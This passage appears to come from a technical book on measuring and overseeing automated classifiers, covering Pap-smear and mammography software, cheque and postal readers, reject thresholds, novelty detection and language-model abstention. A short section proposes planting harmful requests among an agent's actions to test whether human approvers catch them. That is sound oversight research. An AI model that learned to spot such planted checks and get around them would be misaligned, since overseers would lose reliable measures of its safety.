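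This gain did not lead to a measurable fall in cancer. Anttila, Pokhrel and colleagues (2011), in *Cervical cancer patterns with automation-assisted and conventional cytological screening*, followed 503,391 of the women for an average of 6.3 years. The risk of cervical cancer in the PAPNET group was 1.00 times that in the conventional group, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.29. The range is wide because the disease is rare in Finland, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. In an earlier description of the trial, *Alternative technologies in cervical cancer screening*, Anttila, Hakama and colleagues (2006) explained that they wanted to count cancers because many precancerous changes disappear without treatment. A laboratory can therefore find more of these changes without preventing more cancers.

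The Finnish result supports PAPNET as a workable first reader, about as good as the existing method in a well-run programme. It gives much less support to the main reason for buying PAPNET, which was that it would save lives by finding what people missed.

### Computer marks on mammograms

In 1998, the FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays). The software marked suspicious areas, and a radiologist decided whether to investigate them. It is unclear whether the products in the studies below used neural networks, so the studies' results are evidence about how people work with computer marks in general.

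The software spread quickly once insurers paid for it. In 2001, it was used on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, increased its payments in 2002, and by 2008 the software was used on 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and adds that early studies in favour of the software mostly tested whether it could mark cancers on selected mammograms.

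Some tests did include radiologists, but under unusual conditions. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 from women who developed cancer after a negative screening. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings with computer marks and 32% without. With the marks, they also recalled more of the women without cancer, 24% compared with 17%. More than a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, compared with around one in 200 in an ordinary clinic.

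Lehman and colleagues calculate that if the software raised cancer detection by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, a clinic that would have found 4 or 5 cancers in 1,000 women would find one more. To find it, the clinic's radiologists would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones.

The first large study of ordinary clinics covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002, seven of which adopted the software during that time. Fenton, Taplin and Carney reported in 2007 that the detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adoption to 4.20 after. But according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), clinics with the software recalled 32% more women for further tests and performed 20% more biopsies. The researchers estimated that each additional cancer diagnosed came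 with 156 unnecessary recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) summarises a later study by Fenton's group, which covered 1.6 million mammograms and again found more false positives without better detection of invasive cancers.

Lehman and colleagues tested whether radiologists' inexperience with the software or the use of mostly film images could explain the earlier results. They studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

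Lehman and colleagues also compared mammogram readings by 107 radiologists who sometimes used the software and sometimes did not. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. One possible reason is that they paid less attention to areas the software left unmarked. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to report visible cancers that the software had not marked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about their comparison. Half of the 107 radiologists used the software for at least 93% of their readings, so the unassisted readings were fewer and may have come from different clinics with different patients.

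Computer marks had not made careful readers better, but they could apparently make up for the absence of a second reader. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) tested whether one radiologist with the software could replace the two who normally read each mammogram in England. In the randomised trial of 31,057 women, the two methods found virtually the same number of cancers.

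### The Swedish trial

A large Swedish trial of a newer system had much better results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination for risk. Low-risk cases went to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and the AI highlighted suspicious areas for them.

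| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interim results had also shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the better test of whether a programme catches dangerous disease in time. These were 12% less common with AI, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) attributes this to the AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to show that such cancers would not become more than 20% more common with AI, and it met that aim.

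Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been found in that time. Finding them early may save lives if they would have become dangerous later, but if they would never have caused harm, the women had treatment they did not need. Finland's experience with precancers is a reason to wait for the results of later screening rounds.

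The Swedish trial differed from the American studies in several important ways. Its software was newer, and the developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The AI's output determined how many people would read each case, which shifted radiologists' time towards the women most likely to have cancer, whereas the older American software only added marks for radiologists to consider. Without software, radiologists gave false alarms to about 1.5% of healthy women in Sweden, compared with 8.6% in the American clinics. Random assignment also made the trial's two groups comparable, while Fenton and Lehman had to try to achieve this through statistical adjustment.

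Because all of this changed at once, nobody can tell from the comparison how much of the success was due to better software. A clinic that used the same AI only to add marks would be using a workflow that the trial did not test. The Swedish radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, and they used one AI system and one type of X-ray machine.

### Planting known cases in everyday work

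Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, wants hospitals that adopt AI to keep monitoring its effect, because the effect may vary between places and over time. This is difficult in screening, where a missed cancer may take years to appear. A laboratory can measure performance much sooner by seeding, which means secretly adding cases with known labels to the normal workload and counting how many the staff and software find together.

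A laboratory could slip 20 difficult abnormal smears into every 1,000 negative ones, preparing them like any other slide and making sure no patient receives a report based on them. When the staff miss one, a supervisor can check whether the network failed to display the abnormal cells, which calls for work on the network, or a cytologist saw them and judged them normal, which calls for work on staff training or workload.

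Small batches give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the laboratory finds all 20 planted smears, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Bringing that limit down to 3% takes about 100 planted smears without a miss, so the laboratory would have to combine several batches. But combining results from different months can hide a recent decline in performance, and staff may start to recognise slides they have seen before.

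The choice of cases matters even more. Farnsworth and colleagues did something close to seeding when they ran 1,022 smears already known to be abnormal through PAPNET without telling the reviewers the earlier results. The reviewers caught all 124 of the high-grade changes and cancers, which puts the miss rate for such smears below about 2.4%. But people had already found all of these by ordinary reading, so the test could not show how PAPNET would do on the smears that people overlook, which were the reason for using it. The reviewers also called 112 of the 898 milder cases normal. The first reader may have wrongly labelled some of these abnormal, so planted cases need labels confirmed by several experts or a biopsy.

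Companies that have employees approve a language-model agent's actions could use the same method. They could plant harmful requests, such as a payment to the wrong account, among the ordinary ones and count how many the employees stop. The software would need to block any planted action that an employee approves. A short trial in which every fourth request is harmful would probably overstate how well employees catch them in practice, where an employee may see one harmful request among thousands of harmless ones, much like a radiologist facing thousands of false marks. Seeding is harder here than in a laboratory because harmful actions vary far more than abnormal cells do, and a company can plant only the kinds it has already thought of.

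## Sending uncertain cases to people

PAPNET's cytologists looked at images from every slide. A bank that buys a cheque reader to save on clerks can't have a clerk look at every cheque, so it accepts the network's reading when the confidence score passes a threshold and sends the remaining cheques to a person. Engineers call this the reject option.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Chow worked out where the threshold should be in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the network's best answer has probability p of being right. A wrong answer costs C(error), handing the case to a person costs C(referral), and a right answer costs nothing. On average, letting the network answer costs (1 − p) × C(error). The network should therefore answer when:

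(1 − p) × C(error) < C(referral), which gives p > 1 − C(referral) / C(error)

If a clerk costs 5 cents a cheque and a misread cheque costs $5 to correct, the confidence threshold is 99%. If a misread costs only 50 cents, the threshold is 90%. The threshold depends only on these two costs, so it stays the same for a more accurate network, but more of that network's cases pass.

This version assumes the person is always right. If people get a fraction h of the referred cases wrong, the threshold drops by h, because a referral no longer removes all the risk. With h at 2%, the 99% threshold becomes 97%. Referred cases are the difficult ones, so h may be well above a clerk's usual error rate.

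Chow's rule also requires p to be correct. A network is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. For example, a cheque reader whose confidence is too high on 7s could use a higher threshold for 7s than for 0s. A simpler remedy is to run labelled cases through the network, sort them by confidence, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps errors within the limit.

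### How the cheque reader computed its confidence

The cheque reader that NCR sold came from AT&T's research laboratory. Its software first located the areas of a cheque that might contain the amount. It cut the ink in each area into possible characters in several ways and ran a neural network on every piece. The network gave each piece a penalty for each of 95 printable characters and for a "rubbish" class, and a low penalty meant a good match. The software discarded every string that did not form a valid amount, added up the penalties for each remaining string, and chose the one with the lowest total.

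That total can't serve as the confidence. LeCun and colleagues warn that comparing the totals of two different cheques would be meaningless. A long amount collects more penalties than a short one, and faint ink raises the penalty of every reading of a cheque, including the right one. A more useful measure is how clearly the best reading beats the other readings of the same cheque. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, give the formula:

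confidence = e^(−lowest penalty) / Σ e^(−penalty of each reading)

The sum covers all the valid readings, including the best one. Suppose the best reading of a faint cheque has a penalty of 2 and its only rival has a penalty of 8, which gives a confidence of 99.8%. The best reading of a clearer cheque has a penalty of 1, but its only rival has a penalty of 1.2, perhaps because a digit could be a 1 or a 7, so the confidence is only 55%. A threshold on raw penalties would have favoured the second cheque.

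The formula compares only readings the software has constructed. Business cheques also contain dates, cheque numbers and "not to exceed" amounts, which LeCun and colleagues list as possible sources of confusion. If the software missed the area with the real amount and found a neatly printed "not to exceed" amount instead, the wrong figure could receive a high confidence because no other reading scored close to it.

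### What the bank got for a 1% error rate

The bank considered automatic reading worth paying for once a system could read 50% of cheques with less than 1% error, leaving the rest to human operators. Engineers wrote this standard as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong. Le Cun and colleagues measured exactly those figures for their system on a natural mixture of business and personal cheques, so it had little or no margin.

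Business cheques gave better results because most of them are machine-printed. LeCun and colleagues tested the new system and its predecessor on the same 646 cheques, all of which the software had classed as machine-printed. The new system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong, compared with 68%, 31% and 1% for the old one. For a million cheques, the three sets of figures work out as follows:

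| | Bank's minimum | Old system, business cheques | New system, business cheques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 500,000 | 680,000 | 820,000 |
| Sent to people | 490,000 | 310,000 | 170,000 |
| Read wrongly | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors among accepted cheques | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

The last row matters most to anyone who relies on the accepted amounts. At the bank's minimum, the system accepts only about half the cheques, so a "1% error rate" across all cheques means that one accepted amount in 51 is wrong.

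The new system would send clerks 140,000 fewer cheques in every million. The evidence for this reduction is strong, because rejects fell from 31% to 17% of 646 cheques, or from about 200 to about 110, far more than chance would produce. The error rate is much less certain, since 1% of 646 is only six or seven cheques. With six errors, the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.3% to 2.0%, or roughly 3,400 to 20,000 misread cheques in a million. The researchers would have needed about 9,500 cheques to estimate a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points.

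The two systems' identical error rates are also suspicious. The researchers probably set each system's threshold to produce 1% errors and then compared how many cheques each one rejected, which is a sensible comparison. But if they set the thresholds on the same 646 cheques, the 1% was a setting they chose rather than a test result.

LeCun and colleagues credit the improvement to a bigger network with more training data, better use of the rules for valid amounts, and software that was easier to adjust. Systems integrators tested the system independently in 1995 and found it better than other commercial readers. It went into service at one bank in June 1996, and several banks were using it by the time of the 1998 paper.

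### Unread addresses at the US Postal Service

The US Postal Service used the reject option on a far larger scale. When its machines could not read an address, they sent an image of it over telephone lines to a remote centre. An operator there, called a keyer, typed enough of the address for the sorting equipment to print a barcode on the letter. Published accounts rarely specify which machines contained neural networks, but the procedure for rejects would have been the same either way.

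GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), an audit for the US Congress, reports that the Postal Service's own centres handled about 2.8 billion images in 36 weeks at $28.18 per thousand. That is about 2.8 cents per referral, or $79 million in all. Contractors charged slightly less. If we suppose, for illustration, that a misdirected letter cost 50 cents to put right, Chow's rule would refer an image to a person whenever the machine's confidence was below about 94%.

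Keyers processed around 750 images an hour, or one every five seconds. Contractors earned a bonus for exceeding 650 an hour and paid penalties for falling below 640 or missing accuracy standards. The Postal Service set similar accuracy standards for its own staff, but at the time of the audit its centres did not use the program that measured contractors' errors, and it was still negotiating with the unions over how to check its keyers. It knew the cost of a referral to the cent but had a poorer idea of h, the share of referred cases that people got wrong.

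In 1991 the Postal Service expected better machines to eventually make the keyers unnecessary. By 1995 it had dropped any date for phasing them out, and GAO projected 23 billion images a year and at least 17,000 operators. Keyers processed 19 billion images in 1997, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). The workforce numbered about 32,000 at one time, according to The Postal Record (2022), a letter carriers' magazine.

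The Postal Service reduced this work by adding a second machine between the first reader and the keyer. This remote computer reader used the same basic technology but had more time for each image. According to Mailing Systems Technology, a trade publication, it began in 1995 as a "reject processor". The sorter marked each unread letter with a fluorescent barcode, and about 30 minutes later the letter went through again to be matched with the address the second machine had found.

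Handwriting was the main obstacle. In 1997 the remote computer readers could sort only 2% of hand-addressed mail, but by July 1999 they could sort about 53% (Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999)). The upgrade contract offered incentives for read rates above 75% and for fewer errors. The error incentive was needed because a contractor can raise any machine's read rate by lowering its threshold for accepting a reading, which also lets through more errors.

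By 2015 computers could read about 99% of letters, and keyers processed only 2 billion images. USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) reports that the Salt Lake City centre, which opened in 1994 and was expected to last ten years, was still operating in 2024 with more than 730 employees. It had outlasted the other 54 centres. It still had work partly because keyers also handled parcels, and computers could read only about 80% of those.

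### A free warning, and the errors it misses

An operator can calculate the reject rate every hour without knowing the right answers. If the network starts to reject more cases, something has probably changed. For example, the scanner may have become dirty or a new style of cheque may have come into use. Suppose a bank processes 10,000 business cheques a day and normally rejects 17%. Chance alone would usually move the daily rate by no more than about 0.7 percentage points, so a day at 20% is worth investigating. The cause may be harmless, such as more handwritten cheques than usual that day.

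Chow's paper also shows that an operator can calculate the error rate without labels, using the reject rates at different thresholds, which seems even more useful. Suppose that raising the threshold from 90% to 91% rejects another 2% of cases. If the confidences are right, about 9.5% of those cases would have been errors, or 0.19% of all cases. Adding up the errors removed at each step from the current threshold to 100% gives the expected error rate as a share of all cases.

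But both signals come from the network's own confidence, so neither can reveal errors that the network makes confidently. ZIP codes, for example, are split and reassigned, as Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*. A machine with last year's address database may read every character on an envelope correctly and still print the wrong barcode. Because the handwriting hasn't changed, the reject rate stays the same. This is concept drift, and the operator can find it only by checking accepted letters against current addresses.

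A falling reject rate is just as ambiguous. The network may have improved, someone may have lowered the threshold, or the network may have become overconfident about a new kind of case. An unfamiliar input does not always lower the network's confidence, so some designers added a separate novelty score.

Reviewing the cases that a network sends to people does not show how often it errs on the cases it handles alone. A keyer labels only the letters that the machine refused to read, and a fraud analyst labels only the accounts that the network flagged. To learn the error rate among accepted cases, an operator has to pay people to label a random sample of them.

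The Postal Service called this "truthing". Lawson and colleagues proposed a test of one million handwritten images from at least 120 of the 251 sites with remote computer readers. They would use all the images to measure the share that the machines could read, but only 100,000, chosen at random, to measure errors, because truthing was so expensive. Two people could label each image independently, with a third to settle any disagreement. They wanted a very low limit on errors but did not name a figure. A sample of 100,000 would have been large enough to enforce one, since it measures an error rate of 1% to within about 0.06 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 points for the 646 cheques.

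One proposed way to save money was to have the address reader suggest an answer, which a person would confirm or correct. This could have undermined the test, because someone who sees a plausible answer first may approve it too easily and miss some of the confident errors the test was meant to find.

### Confidence and abstention in language models

A language model can also decline to answer by replying that it doesn't know, but many developers have done little to encourage this. Most popular tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and was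 wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the cost of an error in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds:

t = L / (1 + L)

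This is Chow's rule in another form. An error scores 1 + L points lower than a right answer, and abstaining scores 1 point lower, so the threshold is 1 − 1/(1 + L). A penalty of L = 3 gives a threshold of 75%, and L = 9 gives 90%.

They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models of late 2025. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

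A simple check outside the model's first answer worked better. The software asked the same question twice, had the model compare the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Judging by GPT-5's scores when the question did not mention a penalty, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%, while unanswered questions rose from 7% to 44%. That is nearly as large a share as the cheque reader rejected at the bank's minimum, but a quarter of GPT-5's remaining answers were wrong, compared with 2% of the reader's. A system can therefore reject many cases and still make many errors on the ones it accepts. SimpleQA is full of obscure questions, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 was worse at everyday work. The check also misses confident errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

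In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) examined whether models use the stated threshold. The main experiment covered 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights each. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed how often they abstained, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the threshold.

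Moon then moved the threshold outside the model, as in the cheque reader. The software prompted the model in a fresh conversation to judge whether its answer was correct, and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes". It used labelled questions to convert that probability into a realistic estimate of the chance that the answer was right, and released the answer only if the estimate passed the threshold. At a 50% threshold, the models answered 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 75%, they answered 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 90%, they answered 4%, of which 89% were right.

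The labelled questions were necessary. For one model with a 75% threshold, the unconverted probabilities scored far worse than never answering. Probabilities converted using 100 labelled questions still scored slightly worse than never answering. They scored better with 200, a number of labelled cases that any company with a narrow task can collect.

But those cases must resemble the ones the model will receive. When Moon fitted the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, with the threshold again at 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. When the two collections were swapped, the method was merely too cautious. An operator could easily cause such a shift by opening a customer-service model to a new group of customers.

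Changing the model can also invalidate the threshold. Moon compared each model before and after preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models rate higher. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose by 9 percentage points on average while accuracy hardly changed. An operator should therefore check the threshold against labelled cases after every model update, even if the new version does just as well on ordinary tests.

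Training a model to apply the threshold itself was less reliable than enforcing it in separate software. Moon trained one model to abstain when its chance of being right was too low, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Such a sentence can't switch off a threshold in separate software, although it might still change the answer or the confidence that the software receives.

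Moon's models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which do respond somewhat to stated penalties. Still, both studies suggest that an operator shouldn't assume a model will apply a threshold just because its instructions contain one.

Neither study tested agents, which have to decide whether to ask a person before they act. Chow's rule would still apply, but the threshold would vary by action. If a person's review costs $2 and a wrong payment costs $500, the agent should pay without asking only when it is at least 99.6% likely to be right. If deleting the wrong database costs $50,000, the threshold is 99.996%. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 75,000 independent deletions without a mistake to show that the agent was that reliable. Requiring approval for every deletion would be simpler.

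Small risks also add up over long tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, it has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Asking a person about every step would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. A company could instead let the agent take reversible steps on its own and have a person check the result before the first irreversible one.

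## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

A network's confidence score compares its possible answers but doesn't measure how closely the input resembles the training data. Smieja and Mühlenbein illustrated the problem in 1992 with the example of a dog putting its paw on the writing tablet of an unattended handwriting reader. The reader should reject this input, but a network that has learned only the ten digits will report one of them, perhaps with high confidence.

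### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Suppose a network with a single input, vibration level, has learned to tell faulty machines from healthy ones. The healthy machines in its training data vibrated at around 3 and the faulty ones at around 7, and training has produced this formula:

P(faulty) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

At a level of 3 the network gives a 1.8% chance of a fault, and at 7 it gives 98.2%. At 20, far from any level in the training data, it gives about a one in ten trillion chance that the machine is healthy. The training data showed only that the boundary lies somewhere between 3 and 7. Outside that range the formula continues the trend, even though a reading of 20 might come from a loose sensor on a healthy machine.

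Networks with many elements can behave in the same way. Linden and Kindermann reported in 1989 that a network could classify completely random patterns as confidently as the best examples of the classes it had learned. They addressed this by adding such patterns to the training data, labelled as belonging to no class. The cheque reader's "rubbish" class had a similar purpose. Training on examples of rubbish helps with inputs that resemble them, but designers can't collect examples of everything that might turn up.

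Radial basis function networks are easier to monitor than some other types because each hidden element responds strongly only to inputs near a particular point. When an input is far from all of these points, every element responds weakly, and Paven notes that the surrounding software can use this as a warning. Questar used this type of network, but its live version had no novelty check. Nabney and colleagues recommended monitoring the novelty of every input in safety-critical uses.

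### Bishop's score for oil pipelines

Separating oil, water and gas at sea was expensive, so oil companies wanted to send all three ashore from offshore platforms in a single pipe. According to *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995), they then needed to measure accurately how much of the flow was oil, both to manage the reservoir and to settle accounts when the oil changed ownership.

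One way to measure the proportions of oil, water and gas in a pipe was to shine gamma rays of two energies through it along several lines and measure how much got through. Oil, water and gas absorb the rays differently, so the readings depend on the proportions of the three and on how they are arranged. In a slow flow, gas may lie above oil and oil above water, while in a faster flow they may form rings or mix together. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* reports that networks could determine the arrangement and the proportions with high accuracy, without the uncertainties of a physical model of the flow.

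An operator can't see into the pipe, however. If the flow takes on an arrangement that was missing from the training data, the network will still output an oil fraction, and the figure may look reasonable. Bishop's *Neural Network Validation*, presented in 1993, identifies the difficulty of showing that a network would stay reliable in routine use as one of the main obstacles to using networks in industry. It also identifies novel inputs as an important source of errors. His 1994 journal paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, describes a way to measure novelty.

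The method estimates how densely the training data fill the region around a new input. It uses a standard statistical tool called a Parzen window estimate:

p(x) = (1/n) × Σ [1 / ((2π)^(d/2) × σ^d)] × e^(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the new input, the xᵢ are the n training inputs, d is the number of measurements in each input, and ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the new input and a training input. Each training input adds a small bell-shaped hill centred on itself, and σ sets their width. The score p(x) is the combined height of the hills at x. If it falls below a threshold, the operator should distrust the network's output.

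The calculation needs no labels and doesn't involve the network, so an operator can add it to a finished system without retraining. The warning is also immediate, whereas checking the oil fraction itself would require another measurement.

Bishop examined how an input's novelty related to the reliability of the network's output, and demonstrated the novelty score on the pipeline problem. His 2006 textbook describes the project's oil-flow data, with 12 measurements per case, as synthetic. This made it a sensible test case, because researchers know the right oil fraction exactly and can easily compare novelty with error. But it was probably also an easy one, because a simulation contains only the flow arrangements and sensor faults that somebody thought to simulate, and an operator needs a novelty check mainly for the ones it leaves out.

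### A worked example with one input

Suppose the training data consist of five readings from one sensor: 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12. Three new readings arrive, and the operator scores each of them with two different hill widths:

| New reading | Score with σ = 1 | Score with σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.193 | 0.100 |
| 8.5 | 0.0004 | 0.043 |
| 13 | 0.048 | 0.026 |

With σ = 1 and a threshold of 0.01, the operator would accept readings of 3.5 and 13 but distrust 8.5. A range check would accept 8.5, which lies between the lowest and highest training readings, and reject 13, which lies outside them. Paven criticises range checks for this reason. A network has little data to guide it in the middle of a wide gap, but it may still be fairly accurate just beyond the last training example.

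With σ = 3 the hills are wide enough to fill the gap, and 8.5 now looks more familiar than 13, so any threshold that accepts 13 also accepts 8.5. The operator has to choose σ either by using knowledge of the equipment to judge how far a reading can move before the right answer is likely to change, or by testing which width best predicts errors on labelled cases.

A developer should set the threshold using normal cases kept out of training, so that only a small share of them score below it. Training readings are unsuitable because each one sits at the top of its own hill and so always looks familiar. For example, the reading of 12 scores 0.080 with its own hill and practically zero without it.

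The share of normal readings to flag depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. If a sensor reports once a second and the threshold flags 1% of normal readings, the operator gets 864 false alarms a day. Flagging only one in 10,000 reduces this to about nine, but the developer would need tens of thousands of normal readings to set the threshold. Flagging fewer readings also lets more novel inputs through.

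Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, tried to leave fewer of these choices to the designer. Their method describes the normal data with a small number of bell-shaped functions, adding more during training as needed. It uses the threshold from training to decide whether new data are novel. They used the method to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings, where the novel data are the seizures the doctor is looking for.

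In *Novelty detection in jet engines*, Tarassenko, Nairac and colleagues used Parzen windows and Gaussian mixture models to model the vibrations recorded during pass-off tests, which an engine must pass before it leaves the factory. A manufacturer has many recordings of healthy engines and few of any particular fault, so a model of normal vibration can warn of a fault that nobody has recorded before. The model can't identify the fault, so an engineer still has to investigate.

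### Asking ALVINN to redraw the road

ALVINN's road images had 960 pixels each, too many for a density estimate from a few minutes of driving. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau used the network's small hidden layer instead. He added an output for each pixel and trained the network to produce both a steering direction and a copy of the input image.

To copy its input image, the version of ALVINN with five hidden units had to compress 960 numbers into five and then expand them again. It could do this only by using regularities in its training images, such as the position and angle of the road edges. A different kind of road didn't have the same regularities, so the network copied it poorly.

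Pomerleau measured the quality of the copy by its correlation with the original:

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I × σ_R)

I is the original image, R is the copy, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of their brightness values. The first term in the numerator is the average of the point-by-point product of the two images. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. Pomerleau chose correlation because it is unaffected by overall brightness and contrast, which could vary even on familiar roads.

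He tested the method on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path, passed an intersection and became a two-lane street. The network had learned only single-lane driving. At each point he measured the steering error by comparing the network's steering with a person's. The steering error and the reconstruction error were both low on the path and rose at the intersection and on the street. The correlation between them over the whole stretch was 0.92.

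This is strong evidence that the method could detect a change of road type, but weaker evidence that it could pick out individual steering mistakes. If reconstruction error and steering error were both low for every image of the path and both high for every image of the street, the overall correlation would be high even if the two errors were unrelated on either road alone. The quarter-mile stretch also contains only one change from path to street, so its many images are far from independent tests.

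Pomerleau used the score to set the van's speed, so that it drove faster when the reconstruction was good and slower when it was poor. The software also used the score to correct the van's position on a rough map. If the map showed an intersection ahead and the reconstruction error suddenly rose, the van had probably reached the intersection.

Pomerleau also used reconstruction error to choose between networks. He trained one network on single-lane roads and another on two-lane roads, and each had low error on its own type of road and high error on the other. The computer ran several networks at once and steered with the one that had the lowest error on the current image. The van drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

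Other methods of the time trained a separate component to divide the work between networks, and this component had to be retrained whenever the set of networks changed. With Pomerleau's method, an engineer could add a network for a new type of road without changing the others. The computer could also detect that no network was suited to the road, because all of them had high reconstruction error, whereas a component that only ranks the networks would still pick one.

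Sylvester and de Lemos use the same arrangement for computer security in *Identifying Novelty in Network Traffic*. They train one network to reconstruct normal traffic and another to reconstruct malicious traffic. A third component compares the two and labels the traffic normal, malicious or novel.

Pomerleau attributed his results to the network's few hidden elements and its narrow training. A network with enough hidden elements could learn to copy almost any image, so unfamiliar images would no longer trigger a warning. He also worried that making the hidden elements encode irrelevant scenery would worsen the steering, though his tests showed no sign of this. His 1994 journal version, *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving*, still recommends the method only for a "restricted class" of networks.

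Another weakness is that the score treats every part of the image alike. Unusual shadows beside the road could make the copy poor even when the road edges were clear. A person standing in the road might cover only ten of the 960 points and barely affect the score.

### Where familiarity misleads

Density estimates need far more data as the number of measurements grows. If each measurement can fall into ten ranges, two measurements have 100 combinations of ranges and Bishop's 12 have a trillion. Even a million training examples would miss nearly all of those combinations.

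The estimate can work with much less data if the measurements vary together. The 12 gamma-ray readings depend mostly on the proportions of oil and water and the arrangement of the flow, so only a small fraction of the possible combinations of readings occur in practice. Bishop, Svensen and Williams developed a density model that describes many measurements in terms of a few hidden variables, and tested it on pipeline data.

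In images, density can be misleading even when the estimate is perfect. If an image has 960 brightness values that vary independently, each following a bell curve, the most probable image has every value exactly at its average. This featureless picture is unlike anything in the training data, yet its density is about 10^208 times that of a typical training image, because typical images differ slightly from the average at hundreds of points and each difference lowers the density. Nalisnick and colleagues found a related failure in much larger networks in 2018. Density models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher scores to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs like those they were trained on.

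A novelty check can also miss concept drift. For example, if the water in a pipeline became saltier, it would absorb more gamma rays. Readings similar to the training data might then correspond to a different mixture, and Bishop's score would not flag them.

A network can also be right about an input unlike its training data. For example, a steering network may handle a road of an unfamiliar colour well if the road's edges are clear. An operator who rejects every unusual input also discards correct answers, so it is worth using labelled cases to check how often the network was wrong on the rejected inputs.

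### When the training data is much of the written record

A language model, unlike ALVINN, comes with a density estimate built in. It learns to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a whole text, and an operator can turn this into an average surprise per token:

surprise = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(token t, given the earlier tokens)

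T is the number of tokens. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can easily compute the score, but it measures unusual wording better than it measures the risk of a wrong answer. For example, an order number made of random digits is very surprising but usually harmless, while a fluent question based on a false assumption can lead to a wrong answer even though it may contain no surprising words. Ren and colleagues found in 2022 that this kind of score did not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs to summarisation and translation models.

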